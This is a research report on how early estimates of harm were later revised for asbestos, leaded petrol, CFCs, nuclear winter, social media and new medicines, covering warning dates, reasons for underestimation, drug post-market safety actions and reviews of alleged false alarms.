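In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June the judge refused to throw out the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube is also challenging the result (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

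A verdict like this one is not a scientific finding, though it matters a great deal to the companies. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms had harmed one woman, which research on groups cannot directly establish. Similarly, a clinical trial can show that a heart operation saves lives without showing which survivors would have died without it. In a Californian civil case, only nine of 12 jurors have to agree, and they need only think the claim more likely true than not. They also judged how the companies had behaved, which has no bearing on the size of the effect. Nobody can repeat a court case with a new sample to check the result. For the same reasons, a successful appeal would not show that social media is safe, especially if the judges decide it on a point of law.

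### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Indonesia followed on 28 March 2026, according to *Beyond the Ban* (Putri, 2026). Laws like these could eventually provide the group-level test that researchers lack, but only if they change what children do.

So far the Australian law has changed fairly little. A study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months later, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account. Daily use was stable at ages 12–13, fell slightly at 14–15 and rose among those over 16. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) describes a study in which the share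 of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%.

The newest results are no more encouraging. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 surveyed in July 2026, 105 had kept or opened at least one account since the law began (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

These studies show that platforms have enforced the law weakly, but not yet whether keeping children off social media helps them. If one child in ten stops using social media and each of them gains 0.2 standard deviations in mental health, the average gain for all children is 0.02, which is several times smaller than the margin of error in a study of 400 people. So if mental health in Australia does not improve soon, that will not be evidence that social media is harmless.

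### Myanmar

Social media may also have contributed to mass violence. In Myanmar, cheap phones brought Facebook to millions of people from about 2014, and many of them used no other part of the internet. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Soldiers and nationalist monks used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

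A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and agreed when it published the review that November that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The company had employed very few reviewers who could read Burmese.

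Facebook accepted the higher estimate, at least in words, but it is unclear how many people would have died without the platform. Myanmar's army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed, and neither inquiry tried to estimate the platform's share of the blame.

### Which revisions have good support

The best-supported revision is for direct harms to children, such as sextortion and unwanted sexual advances. Officials knew of these dangers in 2008, but the companies' own data show that they are very common. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience direct harms each year.

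There is also fairly good evidence that social media slightly worsens the average user's mood or mental health, since the college study and most of the longer trials found effects in that direction. The size of the effect is less certain, particularly for young teenagers. Natural experiments on broadband, which cover the years when phones were spreading, also mostly point to harm. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young people. But broadband also brings games, pornography and late nights, and one American study covering 2000–2008 found that it improved well-being, probably by creating jobs.

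The claim that social media caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health has weaker support. Allcott and his colleagues note that an index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The larger of their two estimated effects, 0.060 standard deviations, is about a sixth of that. Social media could explain most of the fall only if its effects on whole groups or on children in puberty were several times as large as those measured in individual adults. That is possible, but nobody has yet measured either effect well.

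### The four dates

| | Adolescents' mental health | Violence in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | about 2012 (on smartphones) | about 2014 |
| First credible warning | 2011–17 | 2014 |
| Acceptance | contested (for: Surgeon General, 2023; against: National Academies, 2023) | 2018 |
| First binding restriction | December 2025 (Australia) | none on these grounds |

The 2011 warning was a paragraph of advice to doctors, so someone who wants a warning backed by national data would start with Twenge's 2017 book. Several American states passed age limits before Australia did, but courts blocked many of them. If acceptance requires agreement that social media caused a large part of the decline, it has not happened yet, and Australia passed its law without it.

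## How long the revisions took, who found them and why early estimates were low

Scientific bodies accepted nuclear winter as a possibility three years after the first published warning, but by one count they took more than half a century to accept the harm from leaded petrol. The table gives the four dates for the main harms. The number in brackets gives the years since the previous date, with a minus sign if the event came earlier. The table omits the violence in Myanmar because nobody has estimated how much Facebook contributed to it.

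| Harm | Wide deployment | First credible warning | Acceptance | First binding restriction | Who gave the warning | Evidence | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: scarring | about 1900 | 1898 (−2) | 1930 (32) | 1931 (1) | Factory inspector | Injured workers, dust under a microscope | about 10 |
| Asbestos: lung cancer | about 1900 | 1935 (35) | 1955–64 (20–29) | 1972 (8–17) | Doctors | Case reports | none |
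| Asbestos: mesothelioma | about 1900 | 1960 (60) | 1964 (4) | 1972 (8) | Doctors | Series of 33 cases | none |
| Leaded petrol: lost IQ | mid-1930s | 1925 (−10) | 1977–91 (52–66) | early 1970s (−5 to −20) | University physiologist | Reasoning from known lead poisoning | none |
| Leaded petrol: heart disease | mid-1930s | early 2000s (about 65) | 2023 (about 20) | none | Epidemiologists | Blood surveys matched to deaths | 4–6.5, disputed |
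| CFCs: gradual ozone loss | 1950s–60s | 1974 (about 15) | 1976 (2) or 1988 (14) | 1978 (2 or −10) | University chemists | Calculation | about 3 |
| CFCs: ozone hole | 1950s–60s | 1984–85 (about 25) | 1987–88 (2–4) | 1989 (1–2) | Scientists at government polar stations | Ground measurements | none |
| Nuclear winter | 1950s | 1982 (about 30) | 1985, as a possibility (3) | none | Atmospheric chemists | Calculation | none |
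| Social media: teenagers' mental health | about 2012 | 2011–17 (−1 to 5) | contested | 2025 | Doctors' association, then a university psychologist | Surveys | none |

Only three of the nine harms have a revision factor, and each comes from a narrow comparison. The factor of 10 is for asbestosis at Britain's 1969 dust limit, and the factor of 3 is for ozone loss in northern winters. The range for heart disease comes from comparing IHME's older death toll with its newer one and with Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's. For the other six harms, either nobody had published an early figure or the early figure measured something else. Most of the revisions added a new harm and left the old figure unchanged. The cases are therefore weak evidence for any rule about the factor by which early estimates are likely to be too low.

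### How the choice of dates changes the delays

The warning about CFCs came in 1974, and how long it took to be accepted depends on which event counts as acceptance. The National Research Council accepted in 1976, two years after the warning, that CFCs could cause a serious loss of ozone. The ozone hole was reported in 1985, 11 years after the warning, and the Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988, 14 years after it.

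The delay for lead is 12 to 26 years if counted from Patterson's 1965 paper, and at most 12 years if counted from Needleman's 1979 study of children's teeth. It is far longer if counted from 1925, when Yandell Henderson warned that lead would slowly poison the public, but he did not mention IQ.

Asbestos has the same problem. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013), the last chapter of its second collection, dates the identification of asbestosis to 1906–1929 and of asbestos lung cancer to 1955. With those dates, the delay for asbestosis falls from 32 years to between one and 24, and the delay for lung cancer almost disappears. Requiring more evidence before counting something as a warning makes the warning date later and the delay look shorter.

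The date of the first restriction on lead in petrol depends on the country. Germany and Japan had limits by the early 1970s, but the European Union set its first, 0.4 grams a litre, in 1981, according to the European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation*.

### Who gave the warnings

None of the first warnings in the table came from a company that made the product, although asbestos firms and Meta both had unpublished evidence of harm. The early warnings about asbestos came from people who met the victims, while those about CFCs and nuclear winter came from chemists who had no cases of harm to examine.

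In its larger set of cases, the European Environment Agency found that a similar range of people had raised alarms, including fishermen, beekeepers and patients. In Minamata, a Japanese town where a factory had released mercury, a mother suspected that the mercury had harmed her son before birth. Experts dismissed the idea because they assumed the placenta protected the child. But the agency reviewed hazards that had proved real, and nobody has counted how often similar people raised false alarms.

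Scientists accepted warnings fastest when the harm was easy to distinguish from other harms. Acceptance took four years for mesothelioma, which is very rare without asbestos, and two to four years for the ozone hole. Lung cancer, low IQ scores and heart disease are common and have many causes, and acceptance took decades for each on at least one reasonable choice of dates. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* gives three more examples of quick action: DES, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women; vinyl chloride, used to make plastic; and the pesticide DBCP. Regulators acted on each after four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or, for DBCP, of damage to men's sperm.

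Even a distinctive harm can be discovered late. Doctors recognised mesothelioma quickly once they had a group of patients to study, but by then asbestos had been in wide use for 60 years.

### Seven reasons for low estimates

The earlier sections point to seven reasons why estimates were too low. No single reason clearly fits all five cases.

| Reason | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Nuclear winter | Social media |
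|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An endpoint nobody looked for | yes | yes | before 1974 | no | partly |
| Latency | yes | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| A contaminated baseline | no | yes | no | no | possibly |
| A mechanism missing from the model | no | for heart disease | yes | yes | no |
| Exposure that kept growing | yes | yes | yes | until the 1980s | yes |
| Data held by interested parties | yes | yes | little | partly | yes |
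| "No evidence of harm" read as "evidence of no harm" | yes | yes | yes | no | disputed |

The largest revisions came from types of harm that early studies had not measured. The European Environment Agency calls this pattern "harm expansion", and its other examples include PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. In the 1960s, researchers found that PCBs harmed the reproduction of eagles. Researchers later linked them to cancer and to neurological problems in children.

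Early estimates were low partly because scientists tend to study hazards they already know. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean counted articles in 78 environmental and toxicology journals from 2000 to 2009. About 8,900 dealt with lead. Only about 350 dealt with any of 13 widely used chemicals that the EPA considered especially short of safety data, and five of the 13 did not appear at all. The EPA published its list only in 2006, but the numbers had hardly changed by 2011.

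Some early estimates were low because they left out a mechanism rather than an endpoint. The ozone models behind the low forecasts of the early 1980s lacked reactions on cloud surfaces, although scientists had been studying ozone loss for a decade. In the case of nuclear winter, the 1975 panel considered cooling but left out smoke, its main cause. IHME's early figures for lead left out damage to arteries. Leaving out a mechanism can also make an estimate too high. The first nuclear winter model exaggerated the cooling because it had no oceans to warm the land.

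Early death counts understate harm even more when long latency combines with growing exposure. World asbestos use rose about fivefold between the early 1930s and the early 1960s. If a cancer takes 30 years to kill, deaths in the early 1960s resulted from use in the early 1930s. At the same risk per ton, use in the early 1960s would eventually cause about five times as many deaths as were recorded at the time. Neither latency nor growing exposure applies well to nuclear winter today, because its main effects would begin within weeks and the world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s.

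Leaded petrol is the only case where the baseline was clearly contaminated. Merewether's newest asbestos workers had no scarring, so he could compare longer-serving workers with them. The Halley ozone record began in 1957, early enough to show the later fall. The baseline for social media may be similarly contaminated if teenagers who use it also affect classmates who don't.

The lead industry did the most to hold back knowledge of lead's harms, because it controlled nearly all the research on leaded petrol until the 1970s. Patterson told senators in 1966 that health agencies violated their duties when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. But Rowland and Molina, Farman, and Crutzen and Birks did not need company files or military secrets for their findings. Better access to company data would have brought some of these revisions forward but made little difference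 to others.

### When a study finds nothing

The seventh reason is partly statistical, since small studies can miss rare harms. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol relied on a study of 252 people, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. Even if all of them had been exposed, finding no cases among 252 people is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among ten million people with the same exposure, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120,000 cases.

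Grandjean cites researchers who calculated that normal monitoring would fail to detect a steep decline as statistically significant 55% of the time for polar bears and 72–90% of the time for various species of whale. He recommends checking the top of a study's error range as well as whether the range includes zero, because a small study that finds no significant effect may also be unable to rule out a large one.

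Imprecise measurement also usually makes harm look smaller than it is. Suppose exposure doubles the risk of illness from 10% to 20%. If a study has equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people but puts one in five of each in the wrong group, it will find illness in 18% of the "exposed" group and 12% of the other, so the risk will seem only one and a half times as high. Needleman partly avoided this error by testing teeth instead of blood.

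Grandjean lists 13 features of research that can distort its results, of which ten tend to hide a real hazard and three tend to create a false one. Two of the ten are the common conventions of accepting only a 5% chance of a false positive but a 20% chance of missing a real effect. But this count doesn't show which way the total error goes, because one large bias can outweigh several small ones. Publication bias, one of the three that tend to create a false hazard, seems to have inflated the estimated effect of lead on crime several times over.

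### Do scientists avoid dramatic conclusions?

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposes a more general reason for low estimates. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Their mistakes therefore tend to be on the less alarming side, a habit the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama".

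Critics who accuse scientists of alarmism also push them toward cautious estimates, but Brysse and colleagues think scientists would lean that way even without the critics. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too spectacular, even though no industry had a reason to oppose it.

Their main evidence is a comparison of what happened with forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank below the IPCC's worst case. The panel's forecasts also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

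The researchers also examined how the IPCC handled the ice sheets. Glaciers in West Antarctica had begun to change much faster than computer models predicted, so the IPCC no longer trusted the models. Its 2007 report forecast that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, assuming that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole, told the researchers that experts' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports.

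Scientists can be criticized for dramatic warnings, as happened in ozone research. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter turned out warm, the clouds needed for an ozone hole did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

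This evidence has several problems. There are few comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, and at least two use much of the same data, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite an analysis by Roger Pielke, which found that the first IPCC report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming and too much sea-level rise. A simpler explanation for the low ice-sheet forecast is that nobody had a model that worked. Several of the scientists who made the forecast said in interviews that they had used their best judgement. NASA's 1992 warning also shows that scientists were willing to publish a dramatic forecast.

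Evidence since then fits the hypothesis better for ice sheets and sea level than for temperature. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. After allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions, it found that 14 were consistent with the observed warming, and that the models had no general tendency to predict too little or too much. The Arctic's record low for summer ice, set in 2012, still stood in 2025. The IPCC did raise its sea-level forecast. In 2021 it gave a likely rise of up to about one metre by 2100 if emissions were very high, and said it could not rule out nearly two.

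Of the report's five cases, the ozone hole best fits the hypothesis that scientific modesty delayed the revisions. Farman waited several years to publish his low ozone readings, and colleagues told Chubachi to check his instrument. But the first team to calculate the temperatures of a nuclear winter published a more extreme result than most later groups, and early satellite data exaggerated the worldwide loss of ozone. For asbestos and leaded petrol, weak data and commercial pressure explain more of the delay than scientific modesty does.

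### How a consensus report loses the upper tail

A committee can also produce a low estimate even when none of its members is especially cautious. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by members of the same research group, gives an example. Most experts on a panel think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. The panel reports 1–10 because everyone accepts that range as possible and not everyone accepts 100.

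Dropping an outlying estimate matters more when it is high than when it is low. Suppose nine of ten equally reliable experts expect a harm of 5 and the tenth expects 50. Their average is 9.5, so a panel that drops the tenth estimate and reports 5 understates the expected harm by nearly half. If the tenth expert had expected no harm, the average would have been 4.5, and dropping that estimate would have changed the result by only 0.5.

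Something similar happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet. Some scientists feared that it might break up fairly soon, others thought the danger was remote, and others felt that the data could not support an estimate. The panel reported what they could agree on, which was that a warming climate would probably destroy the ice sheet in the long run. The researchers saw the same pattern in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole. They blame the wish to speak with one voice, and the belief that scientists lose more credibility by overestimating a threat than by underestimating it. They add that these pressures do not cause every low estimate, and that seeking consensus does not always produce one.

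As a remedy, they suggest that panels describe serious disagreements and the reasons for them. The 1985 committee on nuclear winter did much of this when it gave a wide range for the smoke and declined to endorse a single temperature. But a panel shouldn't give every high estimate equal weight, since some outliers are mistakes.

### Error bars that are too narrow

Scientists can be overconfident even when a question has no political importance. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much more accurate ones. The true values fell outside the published error bars far more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so the error was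 four times the stated margin. The error bars included random variation between readings but made too little allowance for faults that affected all the readings in the same way.

An estimate made with this kind of overconfidence, such as a measured speed, can be too high as easily as too low. But for harms with a long upper tail, widening the error bars raises the expected harm. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the true harm is within a factor of ten of the best guess, but should have said a factor of 20. With a lognormal distribution, correcting the range leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean from 2.7 times the median to about five times.

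### The wider pattern in *Late lessons*

The European Environment Agency's two volumes cover 34 case studies, many of which show the same causes of delay. In cases from the first volume, people noticed the immediate effects of asbestos, benzene, radiation and several other hazards long before the slower ones, sometimes decades before. The agency suggests treating an obvious injury as a hint that less obvious ones may exist. But a lack of early injuries does not show that a technology is safe, since CFCs did not make anyone ill at first.

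The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* (2001) recommends looking for properties that would make an unknown harm worse. Nobody knew before 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but chemists knew that the gases lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. Looking for such properties is a sensible way to decide what to monitor, but it doesn't give a probability of harm, because many long-lasting substances are harmless.

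The second volume also describes why officials hesitate even when they have evidence of harm. By then the product has often changed, and its makers can say that only the old version was dangerous. Companies and governments may also have invested too much to stop easily. Public money goes mainly to development. Of the €28.5 billion the European Union spent over about two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, only about 3% went to studying their possible hazards. The director's preface to the 2001 volume suggests that a lack of political will mattered more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

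The agency chose its cases because they were well-known hazards, and many chapter authors had taken part in the events. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Morris Greenberg, who had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, co-wrote the one on asbestos. According to the introduction to the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. The representatives pointed to an American book with about 25 examples but declined to write up the strongest half-dozen, and the volume included none. The second volume included a review of alleged false alarms.

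## How often estimates of harm go up and how often they go down

Suppose 100 technologies each have an early harm estimate. Over 50 years, researchers revise ten of the estimates sharply upward and 15 sharply downward, and the other 75 hardly change. A historian who studies only the ten will find that every early estimate was too low, while someone who collects health scares might study only the 15 and find every one too high. Neither can discover that 10% of the estimates were revised sharply upward, because calculating that rate requires counting the technologies they left out.

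The historian can't reliably identify danger signs either. Suppose the manufacturer controlled most of the safety data in eight of the ten cases. If that was also true of 72 of the other 90 technologies, estimates rose sharply for eight of the 80 with this feature, the same 10% as in the whole group. If it was true of only 18 others, the share is eight in 26, or 31%. The historian can't tell from the ten cases which is right. The reasons early estimates for asbestos or leaded petrol were low may explain those cases well, but they don't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly.

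To find a rate, someone has to choose a whole class of technologies first and then follow every member of it.

### New medicines

Medicines come closest to having a full record of revised harm estimates, because regulators list every drug they approve and publish the warnings they add later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, added boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and safety communications, which are public notices about a newly recognised risk. By early 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had received at least one of these. Half of the first actions came within 4.2 years of approval. Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals.

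Karen Lasser and colleagues published an earlier count in 2002, using a narrower definition. Of 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 56 had gained a boxed warning or left the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Should Prescribe Tried-and-True Over New Drugs*. That is about 10%, but many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. Adjusting for this, Lasser's group estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of either outcome over 25 years. The FDA replied that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

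Lasser and others later extended the count to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. Half of the boxed warnings appeared only after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, according to The Hospitalist. Downing's figure was much shorter, at 4.2 years, probably because Downing's group timed the first action of any kind and followed most drugs for about 12 years. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up reviews got a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 before the law.

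Researchers have made similar counts in Canada (*How safe are new drugs?*), in four European countries (*Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*) and for American drugs that treat rare diseases (*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*). The newest count, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on indirect evidence of benefit.

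| Drugs followed | Number | Any later safety action | Withdrawn for safety reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, approved 1975–2009 | 748 | not counted | 4.3% |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | not counted | 3.6% |
| United States, 2001–2010 | 222 | 32% | 1.4% |
| Europe, 2001–2010 | 185 | 29% | 2.7% |
| United States, rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 214 | 69% | 0% |
| United States, early-approved cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | 52 | 69% | 3.8% |

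Both 69% figures are high mainly because they include label warnings that rank below a boxed warning, though many of those lesser warnings describe serious side effects. If only boxed warnings, suspensions and withdrawals are counted, the share for rare-disease drugs falls to 14.5%. Among the cancer drugs, 11.5% gained a boxed warning.

The rate may also depend on how hard people look for harms. For 13 of the cancer drugs, the follow-up studies that the FDA required to confirm the benefit also had to examine safety. Twelve of those 13 later received a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have picked the riskier drugs for closer study, but closer study also finds more harms.

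*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers only drugs that left the market, so it can't show how often drugs are withdrawn. The median time from launch to withdrawal was 18 years, or ten years for drugs launched after 1960. The shorter delay for newer drugs is partly an artifact, because a drug launched in 2000 could not yet have been withdrawn after 30 years.

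### Why approved drugs tend to look worse later

Most of the trials that support a drug's approval include fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. Doctors will discover most such effects after approval, and each discovery adds to the drug's list of known side effects.

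The approval process also tends to make later estimates of harm higher than those from trials. Suppose 100 drugs each seriously harm two patients in 1,000, and companies test each drug on 1,000 people. By chance, about 14 of the trials will have no cases, 27 will have one, 27 will have two, and the rest will have three or more. If the regulator approves only the drugs with two cases or fewer, their trials will average 1.2 cases. Because the true rate is two, better data will make these drugs look about 1.7 times as harmful as they did in the trials, even though no drug has changed and nobody has hidden anything. A regulator can correct for this only by assuming that a drug is somewhat more harmful than its trial showed.

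Other technologies may go through a looser version of the same filter. Companies and governments drop some products that look dangerous early on, and some of those that reach wide use looked safe in their first tests only by chance.

### What a safety action shows

A safety action shows that a regulator has recognised a risk it thinks doctors should know about, but it gives almost no information about how much the total known harm has grown. For example, two drugs could each get one boxed warning. The first was already known to cause 2,000 serious bleeds a year, and doctors found that it also causes 20 cases of liver failure, which raises the number of known serious injuries by 1%. The second was known to cause 20 serious injuries a year, and doctors found 2,000 more, which multiplies the number by 101.

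Withdrawal is a stronger sign of harm than a boxed warning. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a drug with a boxed warning can stay on sale, while a withdrawal means that nobody can manage the risk well enough for the approved use. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that withdrawals are rare and may depend on things other than safety. A regulator may, for instance, withdraw a painkiller that is safer than a cancer drug it allows, because patients have many other painkillers but no alternative to the cancer drug.

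Regulators with similar evidence also make different decisions. Of the 53 European medicines with a safety communication or withdrawal, only 17 had one from all four national regulators.

### Why good news leaves fewer records

A drug that turns out to be safer than expected doesn't prompt a safety action. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* includes follow-up studies that found nothing significant and new, or found side effects that matched the known profile. Such studies are useful to doctors but add nothing to a count of safety actions. These counts also leave out newly discovered benefits. One reply to Lasser's study, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was that cholesterol-lowering drugs were found to have large additional benefits after they went on sale.

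*New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents After Their Initial FDA Approval* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) tracked warnings for 37 cancer drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years. The number of boxed warnings rose for ten drugs, fell for four and stayed the same for 23. Less serious warnings mostly increased, from an average of 5.1 per drug at approval to 8.5 after ten years.

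Ten rises against four falls suggests that upward revisions are more common, but the numbers are small. If these 14 drugs were a random sample, the true share of rises could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The FDA also demands more evidence to remove a boxed warning than to add one, according to Slade, Lynch and Dickerson (2025), in *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications of Recombinant Human Platelet‐Derived Growth Factor*. They report that over about a decade the agency added 65 boxed warnings and removed nine. Some warnings that are still on labels are therefore probably wrong. (None of this conflicts with the rule that a calibrated forecast has no predictable direction, because a label lists established harms and is not a forecast.)

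### Warnings that shrank or failed

In 2008 the FDA added a boxed warning about cancer to Regranex, a gel that helps foot ulcers heal in people with diabetes, and the warning took ten years to remove (Slade et al.). The gel contains a growth factor, a protein that makes cells multiply, so regulators watched for cancer from the start. In an early study of insurance records, patients who had used three or more tubes seemed to be 5.2 times as likely to die of cancer as similar patients who had not used the gel. The range was 1.6 to 17.6, with only four cancer deaths among these heavy users. European regulators thought the same data were inconclusive and asked for a bigger study.

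With a longer follow-up, the ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.4, and the range now included no effect. Researchers then used records from American veterans' hospitals to compare 6,429 users of the gel with the same number of similar patients who had never used it. Cancer killed 197 of the users and 206 of the others, and the ratio for heavy users was 1.0. The FDA removed the warning in 2018. Lynch has an interest in the story because he heads the company that makes Regranex, but the FDA accepted the evidence.

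The first figure was likely to fall. The researchers had found no clear increase in cancer deaths among all users, and had singled out the heavy users after collecting the data. Regulators acted on an unusually bad result from a small group, and such results are often partly due to chance. This kind of selection tends to make first estimates of harm too high for products that raise alarms, just as it makes them too low for drugs that win approval.

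The warning about saccharin, an artificial sweetener, turned out to be wrong for a different reason. Researchers found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't cause cancer in people the way it does in rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) argue that the label was justified when the government introduced it, since nobody could have known that rats would be the only species affected. More rat experiments would have confirmed the wrong answer, because the error was in assuming that the results applied to people.

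Forecasts of the ozone loss from supersonic aircraft rose, fell and changed sign. In 1970 Boeing's research laboratory calculated that water vapour from a large fleet would destroy 3.8% of the ozone layer. The next year, Park and London calculated a loss of 1.8% from nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The chemist Harold Johnston noticed that they had used a reaction rate 10,000 times too high. He repeated the calculation with the correct rate and a new measurement of another reaction, and got a loss of 49%.

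*The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (Johnston, 1981) traces the later results from the Livermore model, which also produced many of the CFC forecasts. The Livermore group used the same amount of exhaust each time.

| Date | Forecast effect on total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | gain |
| 1981 | about 5% loss |

The estimate could change sign because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the atmosphere but help create it below about 13 kilometres. The net effect is the difference between the two, and new measurements of reaction rates kept changing the estimate. Dividing the 1981 figure by the 1972 figure gives a revision factor of about 0.15.

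Observations could not settle how much ozone the fleets would destroy. American and Soviet nuclear tests in 1961–62 had put large amounts of nitrogen oxides into the lower stratosphere, and modellers calculated that this should have reduced ozone by up to 4% in 1963. But ozone varies so much from month to month that nobody could tell whether the loss had occurred. Nobody built the large fleets, so their effect could not be measured directly. Johnston thought in 1981 that scientists could not yet prove such fleets either safe or unsafe. The size of the harm was still unknown, so it would be wrong to call the original warning a false alarm.

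### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner set out to find out how often governments had acted against risks that did not exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions:

- a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it;
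- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67–95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Only four cases passed. Counting the entries in their published list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm with no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
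| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were food irradiation, a corn disease that did not return on a large scale in 1971, and the 1976 swine flu programme. Only saccharin and food irradiation involved the safety of a product that regulators had restricted.

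The critics' best point is that the two main categories have very different standards. Cox, a risk analyst, was responding to an earlier version of the review by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that it labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. It sometimes did so because no safe threshold was known, for instance, or because it treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. The Scientific Alliance, in an article on Cambridge Network, adds that "high confidence" is the reviewers' own judgement and that the definition excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. (The article also complains that the review lists the MMR vaccine as unresolved, but the review lists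 it as an unregulated alarm.)

Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because it damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but the government programme they cite also found no known damage to most forest ecosystems. Estimates of harm can be far too high even when the risk is real, and the review had no category for such cases.

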